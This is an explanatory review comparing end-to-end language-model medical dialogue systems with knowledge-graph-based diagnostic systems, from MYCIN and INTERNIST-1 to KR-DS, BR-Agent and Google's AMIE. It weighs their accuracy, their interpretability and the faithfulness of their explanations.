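# Interpretability and accuracy in medical dialogue systems: end-to-end models compared with systems that reason over knowledge graphs

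## Two kinds of medical dialogue system and what it means to inspect them

A medical dialogue system is software that questions a patient over several turns and then gives a diagnosis, a triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care) or advice. Developers hope to use these systems to take a patient's history before a doctor's appointment and to triage patients when a clinic is short of time. Unlike an exam question, which contains the relevant facts, a patient gives only a few of them, often vaguely, so the system has to ask for the rest.

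Medical dialogue systems have two basic designs. An end-to-end model learns from data how to reply to a conversation, and has no explicit store of medical facts that it must consult. A knowledge-grounded system has such a store, usually a graph of diseases and symptoms, and its questions or diagnoses come from that store or must stay within it. People compare the designs on accuracy and on interpretability, which is the degree to which a person can find out how a system reached its output.

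### One consultation in both designs

*Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) gives "my belly feels weird" as an example of how people describe symptoms early in a consultation. Suppose a patient who types this has appendicitis, and a few good questions would reveal pain low on the right side.

A present-day end-to-end model is a large language model, a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict how a text continues. During training it absorbs facts, such as that appendicitis causes pain in the lower right abdomen, but it stores only numerical weights, often billions of them, and no individual weight records such a fact. Researchers call what the model has absorbed parametric knowledge. To reply to a patient, the model computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the survey *Medical Dialogue*, Shi, Liu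 and colleagues (2024) write the probability of a reply given the conversation so far as $p(y_1,\dots,y_{T'} \mid x_1,\dots,x_T)$, where the $x$ are the words of the conversation and the $y$ are the words of the reply. The model produces both "Where does it hurt?" and, a few turns later, "this could be appendicitis" in this way, without needing a separate step to score a list of diseases.

Afterwards the doctor has the transcript, along with any step-by-step reasoning the model wrote out with its answer, called a chain of thought. The doctor can also change one of the patient's answers, rerun the conversation, and see whether the diagnosis changes. But the model has no file of medical facts that the doctor can open, so if it has learned something false about appendicitis, the doctor can see only the effects on its output.

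A knowledge graph stores medical facts as nodes joined by labelled links. Sherafatmandjoo, Akbari and Rahmati (2026), in *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine*, describe the usual unit as a triple of head entity, relation and tail entity, for instance a drug that interacts with another drug. Graphs vary widely in size. PrimeKG, a graph for precision medicine, has more than 129,000 nodes and 4 million links. The graph that Won and colleagues drew from a Korean textbook for the licensing examination has 338 diseases, 1,395 symptoms, causes and risk factors, and 3,935 links. Some graphs also weight the links, for example by how often a disease produces a symptom.

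In the system that Won and colleagues built on this graph, the belly complaint goes through these steps:

1. A language model with a classifier attached reads the conversation and gives each of the 338 diseases a probability. The system keeps the top two as hypotheses.
2. From those two diseases the system walks three links outward in the graph: to their symptoms, causes and risk factors, then to other diseases that share them, then to the features of these rivals. It drops rivals with a very low probability, which leaves about twenty diseases on average.
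3. The system turns this piece of the graph into plain sentences of the form "Disease A causes Symptom B" and hands them, with the conversation, to a second language model.
4. The second model writes a passage of reasoning, followed by either one question or a list of up to four diagnoses. If it asks a question, the patient answers and the cycle starts again.

The doctor can check much more in this system. It records the probabilities at each turn and the part of the graph that the second model received. The doctor can see whether a question about the site of the pain corresponds to a link in the graph, and an expert who finds a wrong link can correct it. But nobody can tell from these records why the first model gave appendicitis the probability it did. The second model also may not have relied on the sentences from the graph, because its instructions tell it to combine them with the medical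 knowledge it already has.

A system of this type is a hybrid, meaning a knowledge-grounded system in which a language model handles the conversation and some of the reasoning. (Shi and colleagues use "hybrid" for systems that retrieve existing text and use it to generate a reply.) A knowledge-grounded system can also work without a language model, scoring diseases by arithmetic on the weights of the links, which a reader could redo by hand. In either case, the system cannot use the graph to name a disease that the graph does not contain, called an out-of-graph disease. In the emergency department records that Won and colleagues used, about 26 per cent of the patients with a diagnosable disease had one that was not among the graph's original 338.

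### The two senses of "end-to-end"

The label "end-to-end" causes confusion in this literature because it has two meanings. In the first, it means that engineers train all parts of a system together. Older dialogue systems were pipelines of separately trained components. One component extracted the symptoms from the patient's words, another kept track of what was known, another chose the next action, and the last phrased it. Qin, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue*, name two drawbacks of pipelines: the components cannot share what they learn, and an early mistake affects the later components.

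A system trained end to end can still consult stored facts. Qin and colleagues divide end-to-end systems into two kinds, both defined as using a database. "Modularly" end-to-end systems produce intermediate results, such as a list of what the user has asked for, and use them to query the database. "Fully" end-to-end systems generate the reply directly from the conversation and the database.

The other question is where the medical knowledge comes from, and here "end-to-end" means purely data-driven. *MidMed* (2023), a paper on medical consultation dialogues, says that compared with a pipeline, this approach needs no annotated data but has no supervision of the intermediate state. Developers don't have to mark the symptoms in thousands of training conversations, but training also doesn't require the system to produce a list of symptoms that a doctor could later read.

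Some graph-based systems are end-to-end in the first sense only. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Knowledge-Routed Relational Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, presented KR-DS, which trains its parts jointly but chooses its questions using a table of disease and symptom probabilities. Liu, Chang and Zhang, in *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation for Medical Conversations*, discuss KR-DS among the knowledge-grounded systems, and both labels fit. The second sense is the one that matters for interpretability, and "end-to-end model" has that sense wherever it is contrasted with "knowledge-grounded system".

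### From printed rules to language models

People have wanted to inspect diagnostic programs for about as long as the programs have existed. In the 1970s, a group at Stanford developed MYCIN, which advised on infections using if-then rules supplied by experts. One rule was, in effect, that if an organism is gram-negative and has the shape of a coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained its questions and conclusions. When a doctor responded to a question by typing WHY, MYCIN printed the rule for which it needed the answer, with the conditions it had already established and those still open. If the doctor typed HOW to ask about an established condition, MYCIN showed the rule behind it or a reminder that the doctor had supplied the fact in answer to an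 earlier question. MYCIN printed the rules it was actually using, so its explanation was very nearly the same as its mechanism.

Other programs of the period had a broader scope. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* describes a program that Miller, Pople and Myers built at the University of Pittsburgh to diagnose diseases across all of internal medicine. DXplain, from the 1980s, listed the findings that supported each disease it proposed.

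Readable rules explained less than their designers had hoped. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and found that the program could show a rule but not justify it. One rule advised against tetracycline for children under eight, but the rule base did not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. The order of MYCIN's questions could also be misleading, because the program tried the rules for a goal in the order people had entered them. A doctor who wondered why it considered alcoholism before steroids might look for a medical reason when the alcoholism rule had simply been entered first.

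A different kind of symptom checker began to appear around 2018. In *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018) built a system that asks about symptoms the patient did not mention at first. It learned which symptoms to ask about through reinforcement learning, in which it tried questions on simulated patients and received a numerical reward when the dialogue went well. These early systems covered only four or five diseases, and patients could answer only yes, no or not sure. Large language models then let patients talk freely. They now serve as end-to-end models, as in Google's AMIE, a research system for diagnostic conversation, and as components of hybrid systems.

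### Four things that go by the name of interpretability

A developer who calls a system interpretable may mean any of at least four properties, and a system may have one without the others.

A readable mechanism is a computation that a person can follow, like MYCIN's rules or a sum over the weights in a graph. A faithful explanation describes what produced the output, whether or not the whole mechanism is readable. A plausible explanation convinces the reader, but may not be faithful. A checkable source is a link in a graph, a guideline or a textbook page that the doctor can look up. For example, a system might write "I suspect appendicitis because the pain is low on the right side". The doctor can confirm the medical connection in a textbook, and most doctors will find the sentence plausible. But it is faithful only if the patient's answer about the right side moved the system towards appendicitis.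 The system could write the same sentence even if it had settled on appendicitis before the patient mentioned a side.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, mainly called on the field to separate faithful explanations from plausible ones. They considered a judge who sees a program's prediction that an offender will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation is the program's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The same holds for a doctor who overrides a first impression because the software's reasoning looked sound.

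The training data of Won and colleagues give a clear example of written reasoning that does not show how a diagnosis was reached. To teach their second model how to question patients, they had GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, write practice consultations in the role of the doctor. They gave it the patient's true disease in the prompt, but told it to reason like a clinician who does not know the answer, to name at least two suspected diseases in its reasoning, and to put the true disease first in the final list. The resulting text reads like a doctor narrowing down the possibilities, although the first diagnosis on the list was fixed in advance. This is a sensible way to make practice material, and the finished system does not receive the true disease when it questions a patient, so the example does not show that the system's own reasoning is unfaithful. However, the system did learn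 to reason aloud from passages of this kind.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking doctors whether an explanation seems right cannot establish that it is faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the program worked.

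A more direct approach is ablation, which means removing part of a system or its input to see what changes. If an explanation names certain words as decisive, a researcher can erase them and check whether the decision stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for the same scrutiny of models that their makers call inherently interpretable, and this should include systems that reason over graphs. They expect that no explanation will pass every such test, because an explanation simplifies what it explains. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs.

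### Right diagnoses and poor questions

Most systems end with a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the diseases that could explain the findings. Researchers usually report top-k accuracy, which some papers call Recall@k. This is the share of cases whose correct diagnosis is among the first k suggestions. In Won and colleagues' tests on 275 simulated patients drawn from emergency department records, top-1 accuracy was 25.0 per cent and top-4 accuracy was 41.8 per cent.

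Such numbers depend heavily on the set-up. A score from a test with 338 candidate diseases is not comparable with one from a test with five. Won and colleagues measure the average share of a patient's true diseases that the list contains. Because 23 of their patients had two diseases, even a perfect system could reach only 95.8 per cent with a single suggestion. They also match names exactly, so "heart failure" counts as a miss when the record has "congestive heart failure". Mismatches between closely related labels made up 28 of the 162 cases in which the system found no true disease.

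A correct diagnosis also doesn't mean that the consultation was good. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a parent reports that a baby vomited in the night. A system of the 2018 type asks about diarrhoea, a runny nose and sputum, then about sputum again. The parent answers "maybe not" once and "not sure" three times, so the system learns almost nothing before it suggests childhood dyspepsia. KR-DS asks about fever, appetite and bloating. The parent confirms two of these, and KR-DS suggests the same disease.

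The pattern held across their test set of 104 conversations and five diseases. The older design was right in 73.1 per cent of cases, but only 11.0 per cent of its questions asked about a symptom that the real patient and doctor had discussed. KR-DS was right in 74.0 per cent of cases, and 26.7 per cent of its questions matched the real conversation. The difference in accuracy amounts to one patient, while the match rate more than doubled. The match rate is a rough measure, since a sensible question that would have ruled out a disease doesn't count unless the real conversation covered that symptom.

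Part of the reason is that the patient's opening complaint reveals a lot when there are few possible diseases. On a similar data set with four diseases, a simple statistical classifier was right 59 per cent of the time using only the symptoms in the opening report, and 71 per cent when it also had the symptoms from the conversation. The rewards also matter, because Xu and colleagues gave 44 points for a correct diagnosis and deducted one for a question that found no symptom. They observe that the older design, which had no medical knowledge to constrain its questions, often guessed the disease correctly after asking unreasonable and repeated questions. Such guessing would be much less safe with real patients, who may have any of several hundred conditions and may not mention the dangerous symptom until asked.

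Researchers take three positions on medical dialogue systems. Supporters of explicit graphs think a system should compute its questions and diagnoses from medical knowledge that doctors can read and correct. Supporters of end-to-end models think a system should be judged by its results in careful testing, whether or not anyone can inspect how it works. Supporters of hybrids, including Won and colleagues, think a language model should conduct the conversation while a graph supplies and limits the medical knowledge it uses.

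## The case for reasoning over an explicit medical graph

Supporters of explicit graphs want a doctor to be able to find the medical claim behind a system's question or diagnosis, dispute it and get it corrected. A graph allows this because it stores medical knowledge as separate claims. For example, the claim that appendicitis causes pain in the lower right abdomen is a single link, and a doctor can judge it without knowing anything about the program that uses it.

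Rotmensch, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Learning a Health Knowledge Graph from Electronic Medical Records*, used 273,174 emergency department records to build a graph linking 156 diseases to 491 symptoms. A physician read the proposed links in the form "disease A causes symptom B" and marked each as true always, sometimes, rarely or never. A second physician rated the links for 15 of the diseases as a check. The best of three statistical methods had a precision of 0.85 at a recall of 0.6, meaning that 85 per cent of its links were correct at a setting that recovered 60 per cent of the links the physicians accepted. Links marked "rarely" counted as correct.

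The team behind INTERNIST-1, the internal medicine program from Pittsburgh, corrected its knowledge base link by link for decades. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes the process. The team listed a finding under a disease only if two separate groups had reported it in patients they had seen themselves. When the program misdiagnosed a well-documented case, a clinician performed an "autopsy on the system" to look for a gap in the knowledge base. The clinician filled the gap only if published evidence supported the change. Every two or three years, the team reran its textbook cases to check that later edits had done no damage.

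INTERNIST-1 also gave each link between a disease and a finding two numbers, so a doctor who disagrees can say which one is wrong. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding suggests the disease. For alcoholic hepatitis, fever has a frequency of 4, because most patients have it, and an evoking strength of 0, because so many other illnesses cause fever.

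Müller, Gangadharaiah and colleagues (2019), in *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support system development*, argue that machine learning has not made curated medical knowledge bases obsolete. In their view, learned models are good at finding patterns but cannot give a deep understanding of a specific decision, and curated knowledge can help where data are scarce. They built a free knowledge base of more than 2,000 diseases and paired it with a simple algorithm that looks for the smallest set of diseases that accounts for the patient's findings. On 117 published cases, the system ranked the correct disease first 33 per cent of the time. DXplain did equally well, while Isabel, a tool that searches medical texts, managed 15 per cent. The new system's rate was 50 per cent on cases weighted towards fevers and tropical disease, the team's speciality,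 and 8 per cent on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

### Interpretable by construction

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known general argument for readable models. She objects to the common practice of training a black box (a model too complicated for a person to follow, or one whose owner keeps it secret) and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. The second model can't match the first exactly, or nobody would need the first. If the two agree 90 per cent of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten.

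An explanation can match every prediction a model makes and still be wrong about how the model made them. Rudin gives the example of a program that uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both factors correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could predict the program's output well even though the program never used race. A model that is interpretable by construction avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation itself.

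Rudin also gives practical reasons for using interpretable models. One research team noticed that its neural network for reading X-rays was picking up on the word "portable" in the image, which describes the equipment, not the patient. Rudin thinks an interpretable model would have exposed this at once, and grants that an explained black box would have too. A second reason is that people often have information that the model doesn't use. If a doctor can see that a diagnostic score leaves out recent travel, she can adjust for it. With a black box, she can't tell whether the score already includes it.

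Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must predict less well. She reports that on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and symptoms, deep neural networks often do no better than logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) or a short list of rules. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. The larger gains came when people read the results and corrected errors they found in the data.

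Rudin's theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict about equally well on the same data. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. This gives reason to expect an accurate, readable model but doesn't guarantee one, and Rudin acknowledges that finding it can be a hard computational problem. She nevertheless suggests a rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require the makers of a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) say interpretable models should be the default for many such decisions.

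This claim applies to some parts of a medical dialogue system more than others. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits it to "noisy" problems, in which the same input can have different outcomes. She says that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, which she classes as non-noisy. Diagnosis from a list of symptoms is noisy, since two patients with the same symptoms can have different diseases. Understanding "my belly feels weird" is a language problem. Her argument therefore supports a readable calculation for choosing the diagnosis and the next question, but gives little reason to require one for interpreting the patient's sentences. Whether readable models match black boxes at diagnosis is an empirical question.

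### How KR-DS chooses an action

In KR-DS, the 2019 system by Xu and colleagues, a neural network classifies each symptom mentioned in the patient's message as confirmed, denied or uncertain. The system stores the results in a vector with one entry per symptom: 1 for present, −1 for absent, −2 for "not sure" and 0 for not mentioned. The vector has 41 entries for the data set that Xu and colleagues collected from the Chinese health site dxy.com. The dialogue state consists of this vector, the latest actions of the patient and the system, and information about the current turn.

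The system then has to choose one action. It can ask about a symptom, name a disease or end the conversation. Three branches each score every possible action.

The basic branch is a small neural network with one hidden layer that turns the dialogue state into a row of rough scores, $a^r$. This is the older design of Wei and colleagues, and its weights have no medical meaning that a doctor could check.

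The relation branch multiplies the rough scores by a matrix $R$, which has a row and a column for every action:

$$a^f = a^r \cdot R$$

Each refined score is a weighted sum of all the rough ones, so a high score for bronchitis can raise the score for asking about a cough. Xu and colleagues store the weights in a matrix, set them initially to conditional probabilities counted from the data, and then adjust them through training. A doctor can still see which two items each weight connects, but after training the weight is no longer a frequency she could compare with patient records.

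The graph branch works from links between diseases and symptoms. Each link has two weights, much like the two numbers in INTERNIST-1. $P(dis|sym)$ is the probability of the disease given the symptom, and $P(sym|dis)$ is the probability of the symptom given the disease. The branch first scores the diseases and then uses those scores to score the symptoms:

$$P(dis) = P(dis|sym) \cdot P_{prior}(sym)$$

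$$P(sym) = P(sym|dis) \cdot P(dis)$$

In $P_{prior}(sym)$, a confirmed symptom counts as 1 and a denied one as −1. A symptom the patient has not mentioned or is unsure about is set to its prior, its overall frequency in the data. The two sets of results together form the graph branch's row of action scores, $a^k$.

Finally, the system adds the three branches:

$$a = \text{sigmoid}(a^r) + \text{sigmoid}(a^f) + a^k$$

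The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A filter removes symptoms the system has already asked about, and a template turns the chosen action into a sentence.

### The graph branch with numbers

Suppose a patient reports sneezing, and the system is considering allergic rhinitis and a respiratory infection. All the numbers here are invented.

| Symptom | Status | Value | Link to rhinitis | Link to infection |
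|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | present | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Fever | not mentioned | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Congestion | not mentioned | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

To score a disease, the branch multiplies each value by the link and adds the results:

$$\text{rhinitis: } 0.7 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.04$$

$$\text{infection: } 0.3 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

If the patient then denies having a fever, the value for fever changes from 0.4 to −1. Rhinitis falls slightly, to 0.9, and infection falls to −0.4.

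Xu and colleagues write these results as $P(dis)$, but they are scores, not probabilities, because values such as 1.04 and −0.4 fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The method also counts every unmentioned symptom as partial evidence. For example, fever contributed 0.36 of the infection's score of 0.86 before anyone had mentioned it.

The second formula shows which question the branch prefers. It needs the links in the other direction, from disease to symptom. If these are the only two diseases and they are equally common, the numbers in the table determine those links. Congestion occurs in 60 per cent of rhinitis cases and 40 per cent of infections, and fever in 8 per cent and 72 per cent. The scores for the two possible questions are:

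$$\text{congestion: } 0.6 \times 1.04 + 0.4 \times 0.86 \approx 0.97$$

$$\text{fever: } 0.08 \times 1.04 + 0.72 \times 0.86 \approx 0.70$$

The branch would ask about congestion, but fever is the better question. Assuming that symptoms are independent within each disease, ordinary probability theory puts the chance of rhinitis at 70 per cent once the patient reports sneezing. An answer about congestion changes that to 78 per cent (yes) or 61 per cent (no), so rhinitis remains the most likely diagnosis either way. An answer about fever changes it to 21 per cent (yes) or 88 per cent (no). The formula gives higher scores to symptoms that the suspected diseases make likely, and both diseases add to the score of a symptom they share, even though it does little to distinguish them. *MedKGI* (2025) describes a later system that chooses questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty.

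A reader can find this weakness by working through the formula by hand, which is part of the case for such designs. But the finding applies only to the graph branch. Each of the other two branches can add as much as 1 to any action's score, enough to reverse a preference of 0.97 over 0.70, so a reader can't tell from the formula alone how often the graph determines the action.

### What the graph changed

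The KR-DS results are now mainly of historical interest. On the Muzhi data set, which has 710 cases covering four children's diseases, accuracy was 0.65 with the basic branch alone, 0.68 with the graph branch added, 0.70 with the relation branch added instead, and 0.73 with all three. KR-DS was right for 97 per cent of bronchitis cases but only 39 per cent of dyspepsia cases.

On the Dxy data set, from dxy.com, KR-DS correctly diagnosed only one more patient than the older design, but its share of relevant questions (those that matched the real consultation) was more than twice as high. The second result matters more for interpretability because the questions are the part of the system's work that a doctor can follow in the transcript. If most of them are irrelevant to the case, the doctor can't reconstruct a reason for the diagnosis even when it is correct. KR-DS gives the doctor more evidence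 to check, although nearly three-quarters of its questions still didn't match the real consultation.

A third system in the same test, Sequicity, showed the opposite pattern. This general-purpose dialogue model, which generates its output as a sequence of words, asked relevant questions almost as often as KR-DS (24.6 per cent against 26.7) but diagnosed only 28.5 per cent of cases correctly. Evaluations therefore need to measure question relevance and diagnostic accuracy separately.

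Xu and colleagues also asked three people with medical backgrounds to play the patients in all 104 test cases and rate the systems from 1 to 5. KR-DS had the highest average ratings for the validity of its diagnoses, the relevance of its questions and its fluency. The older design had the lowest average for relevance. The raters worked from case descriptions, so their scores are weak evidence of how the system would perform with people who are ill and unsure what matters.

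In KR-DS the graph only adds to the scores, but later designers gave it more control. *EIRAD* (2024) describes a system that removes from the graph any diseases and symptoms unrelated to the patient's complaints, so the learned part of the system cannot choose them.

### Asking to confirm or to distinguish

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) argue in *"My nose is running." "Are you also coughing?"* that designs like KR-DS are still black boxes because they score diseases and questions at the same time. A doctor asks about a symptom because she suspects particular diseases, so Liu and colleagues built BR-Agent to estimate the diseases first and then use that estimate to choose a question.

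The first stage is a Bayesian network, a graph that stores how common each disease is and how likely each symptom is given the diseases. Unlike the graph branch in KR-DS, it calculates true probabilities. If the leading disease passes a set threshold, or the system runs out of turns, BR-Agent gives its diagnosis. Otherwise it chooses a question using two tables:

- The "ensure" table, $M_c$, favours symptoms that often accompany a suspected disease. A positive answer supports the suspicion.
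- The "distinguish" table, $M_m$, favours symptoms with high mutual information, a measure of how much the presence or absence of the symptom reveals about the presence or absence of the disease.

A small neural network looks at the known symptoms and the disease estimate and sets a weight $\mu$ between 0 and 1. With $P_D$ for the disease probabilities, the scores for the possible questions are:

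$$P_S = \mu P_D \cdot M_c + (1-\mu) P_D \cdot M_m$$

In one example, the candidate diagnoses are hand, foot and mouth disease and an upper respiratory infection. The ensure table gives more weight to fever, which is common in both. The distinguish table gives more weight to herpes, which is less frequent but typical of hand, foot and mouth disease. The network sets $\mu$ to 0.3, so the distinguish table has more influence and the system asks about herpes. The patient has it, and the system diagnoses hand, foot and mouth disease with 96 per cent confidence. In another example, $\mu$ is 0.7. Pneumonia is already the most likely diagnosis, at 49 per cent, and the system asks about lung rales, a crackling sound in the chest, to confirm it. The probability then rises to 97 per cent.

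Liu and colleagues assessed interpretability by asking two clinicians to rate decisions by BR-Agent and two comparison systems from 1 to 5. The researchers built the comparison systems themselves because existing ones were too opaque to rate. The clinicians judged whether each question made sense given the system's disease estimate, whether it was reasonable to confirm or to distinguish at that point, and whether the known symptoms supported each diagnosis. BR-Agent averaged 4.30 for questions and 4.39 for diagnoses, while neither comparison system reached 3 on either measure. The clinicians' ratings agreed well.

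These ratings measure whether the reasoning is plausible. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, expert approval does not show that an explanation is faithful. BR-Agent's explanations are partly faithful by construction, because the clinicians saw the same disease probabilities and tables that the system calculates with. The exception is $\mu$, because a doctor can see that its value was 0.3 but not how a neural network arrived at it.

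BR-Agent was also more accurate than the data-driven systems of its time:

| Data set | Diseases | BR-Agent | KR-DS | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dxy | 5 | 84.6% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Muzhi | 4 | 76% | 73% | 73% |
| GMD-12 | 12 | 82% | 69% | 72% |

Liu and colleagues compiled GMD-12 from the hospital records of 2,374 patients. When they replaced the Bayesian network and both tables with an ordinary neural network, accuracy on GMD-12 fell to 65 per cent. The readable structure evidently helped, as supporters of graphs would expect with only a few thousand cases to learn from. The distinction between confirming and distinguishing contributed much less. Without the distinguish table, accuracy on Dxy fell from 84.6 to 83.7 per cent, a difference of one dialogue in a test set of 104, though the system also found fewer of the patients' symptoms.

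The lead did not last. *CoAD* (2023) reports 85 per cent on Dxy for a purely data-driven Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. *DDO* (2025) reports 94.2 per cent on Dxy for a system built on a language model, and 90.4 per cent on GMD-12 for HAIformer, a data-driven rival. The DDO figure is not strictly comparable with the older ones. When the records don't show whether a patient had a symptom, DDO's simulated patient infers a likely answer from the true disease, so its answers can reveal the diagnosis. The older simulated patients would have said "not sure". The results from 2022 fit Rudin's claim that a readable model need not be less accurate on small, structured problems, but they give no reason to expect a lasting advantage.

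### Limits that the supporters admit

In their tests, KR-DS and BR-Agent chose among four, five or twelve diseases. A clinic sees hundreds, most of which would be missing from such a system's graph. Much larger graphs now exist. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes one with 129,815 diagnoses and 340,842 symptoms and findings, derived from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies. The graph keeps the original label of each relation, so a reader can trace a link to its origin. But more facts can also make a graph worse to reason with. Won and colleagues decided against the existing broad graphs because irrelevant information acts as noise during diagnosis.

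The patients in these tests were also unrealistically easy to understand. The simulated patient of Xu and colleagues could only confirm a symptom, deny it or be unsure. Liu and colleagues did not test conversation, since their data contain lists of symptoms and no dialogue. They thought that fixed text patterns could handle patients' wording, because people describe symptoms in fairly regular ways. This is hard to believe, because patients also say vague things, such as that their belly feels weird. Systems that combine a graph with a language model are largely a response to the difficulty of interpreting such wording.

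Yes-or-no answers also lose the severity and timing of symptoms. Miller gives an example from INTERNIST-1, in which appendicitis pain typically starts around the navel, moves to the lower right within hours, and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic bowel inflammation, might have lower-right pain and fever for a long time before developing pain around the navel. The program's input for these two patients would differ only in whether the abdominal pain was entered as "acute" or "chronic". Decades later, Müller and colleagues listed the same gap in their own knowledge base, along with missing diseases and crude handling of negative findings.

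A readable model may also contain numbers that carry no medical information. Liu and colleagues found that many of the probabilities in their Bayesian network stayed near 0.5, their placeholder value. The network needs a separate probability for every combination of the diseases that can cause a symptom. A symptom with ten possible causes has 1,024 combinations, and records of patients with one disease each can cover only ten of them. A doctor who looked up one of the others could mistake the placeholder for a medical estimate.

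The best method in the study by Rotmensch and colleagues, called noisy OR, avoids this. It assumes that each disease a patient has gets its own independent chance to cause the symptom. If disease $j$ fails to cause symptom $i$ with probability $f_{ij}$, and the symptom appears for some other reason with probability $l_i$, then:

$$P(\text{symptom } i) = 1 - (1 - l_i)\prod_j f_{ij}$$

The product covers only the diseases the patient has. A symptom with ten possible causes now needs eleven numbers, and a doctor can question each one. The tradeoff is that the model can't represent interactions between diseases.

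The oldest complaint about explicit medical knowledge bases is the work of maintaining them. According to Miller, adding one disease to INTERNIST-1 took two to four weeks of full-time work, in which a contributor read 50 to 250 articles and listed 85 findings on average. By 2010 the knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years of work. When a colleague designed a successor that could represent time and severity, Jack Myers, the project's senior physician, gave up on building its knowledge base, saying he had already put in a person-decade and did not have a person-century left.

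A graph for diagnosis takes much less work to maintain than one for advice about treatment. Miller estimates that the known findings for a typical disease change by 1 to 3 per cent a year, while the best treatments can go out of date within a few years.

Learning links from patient records saves labour but introduces new errors. Rotmensch and colleagues warn that records show correlations, which are easy to mistake for causes, and that doctors leave out what they consider irrelevant. Someone with medical training still has to review the links. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expert time and computation to build, but argues that for high-stakes decisions the extra effort is worth it to avoid a flawed model.

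## The case for end-to-end models judged by their results

Supporters of end-to-end models train a language model on a very large amount of text and ask clinicians to test how well it conducts consultations, rather than to write down medical knowledge link by link. They accept that nobody can read such a model the way a doctor can read a graph. Their chief example is Google's AMIE, which has been tested first with simulated patients and then in a real clinic.

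### How AMIE learned to take a history

A language model learns to predict the next word during pretraining, when an algorithm gives it passages of text and adjusts its weights to make the word that came next more probable. The model learns medical facts because they help it predict medical text, although nothing in the procedure refers to diseases.

Pretraining doesn't teach a model to interview patients. Given a complaint about belly pain, it might continue the text as a magazine article on digestion. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaLM 2, a general language model from Google, on 11,450 medical exam questions, small sets of expert-written answers and summaries, and about 89,000 transcripts of clinic visits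 in the United States.

The transcripts left out many conditions and were full of interruptions, slang and half-finished references. To fill the gaps, the team had AMIE produce consultations by talking to itself:

1. AMIE wrote a patient case for a given condition, using web pages about its symptoms, typical patients and treatment.
2. One copy of AMIE played the patient, another played the doctor, and a third decided when the conversation was over.
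3. A fourth copy, which knew the true diagnosis, criticised the doctor. The doctor then interviewed the same patient again. The team ran this cycle of criticism and repetition twice.
4. The team discarded conversations in which the doctor failed to reach an accurate diagnosis and fine-tuned AMIE on the rest. The new version then produced the next batch.

Each batch had 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. At INTERNIST-1's rate of two to four weeks per disease, experts would need at least 200 person-years to cover these conditions by hand. The drawback is that AMIE both wrote the cases and criticised the consultations. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the critic's feedback limited how much the method could improve the conversations.

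Developers may no longer need to fine-tune models for medicine. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE on real patients. For this version, Google used its general model Gemini 2.5 with no extra medical training. The team instead refined the model's written instructions, using feedback from clinicians and practice runs with simulated patients.

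### How it chooses the next question

KR-DS gives every possible question a score and picks the highest. AMIE has no list of questions to score. In the 2025 version, the model runs three times before each reply:

1. It summarises the patient's symptoms and history, writes a current differential diagnosis, notes what information is missing, and states its confidence and how urgent the case seems.
2. It reads the conversation and these notes, then drafts a reply. The draft usually asks for the missing information. If the notes express enough confidence, it presents the diagnoses, and if the case looks dangerous, it recommends immediate action such as a trip to the emergency room.
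3. It revises the draft to remove factual errors and repetition, show empathy and improve the layout.

If the notes on the patient with the strange-feeling belly list appendicitis and a stomach infection, and record that the site of the pain is unknown, the model is much more likely to produce "Where does it hurt?" The notes influence the question only as text that the model reads. The model doesn't calculate how much each possible answer would narrow the list, as a system based on information gain does.

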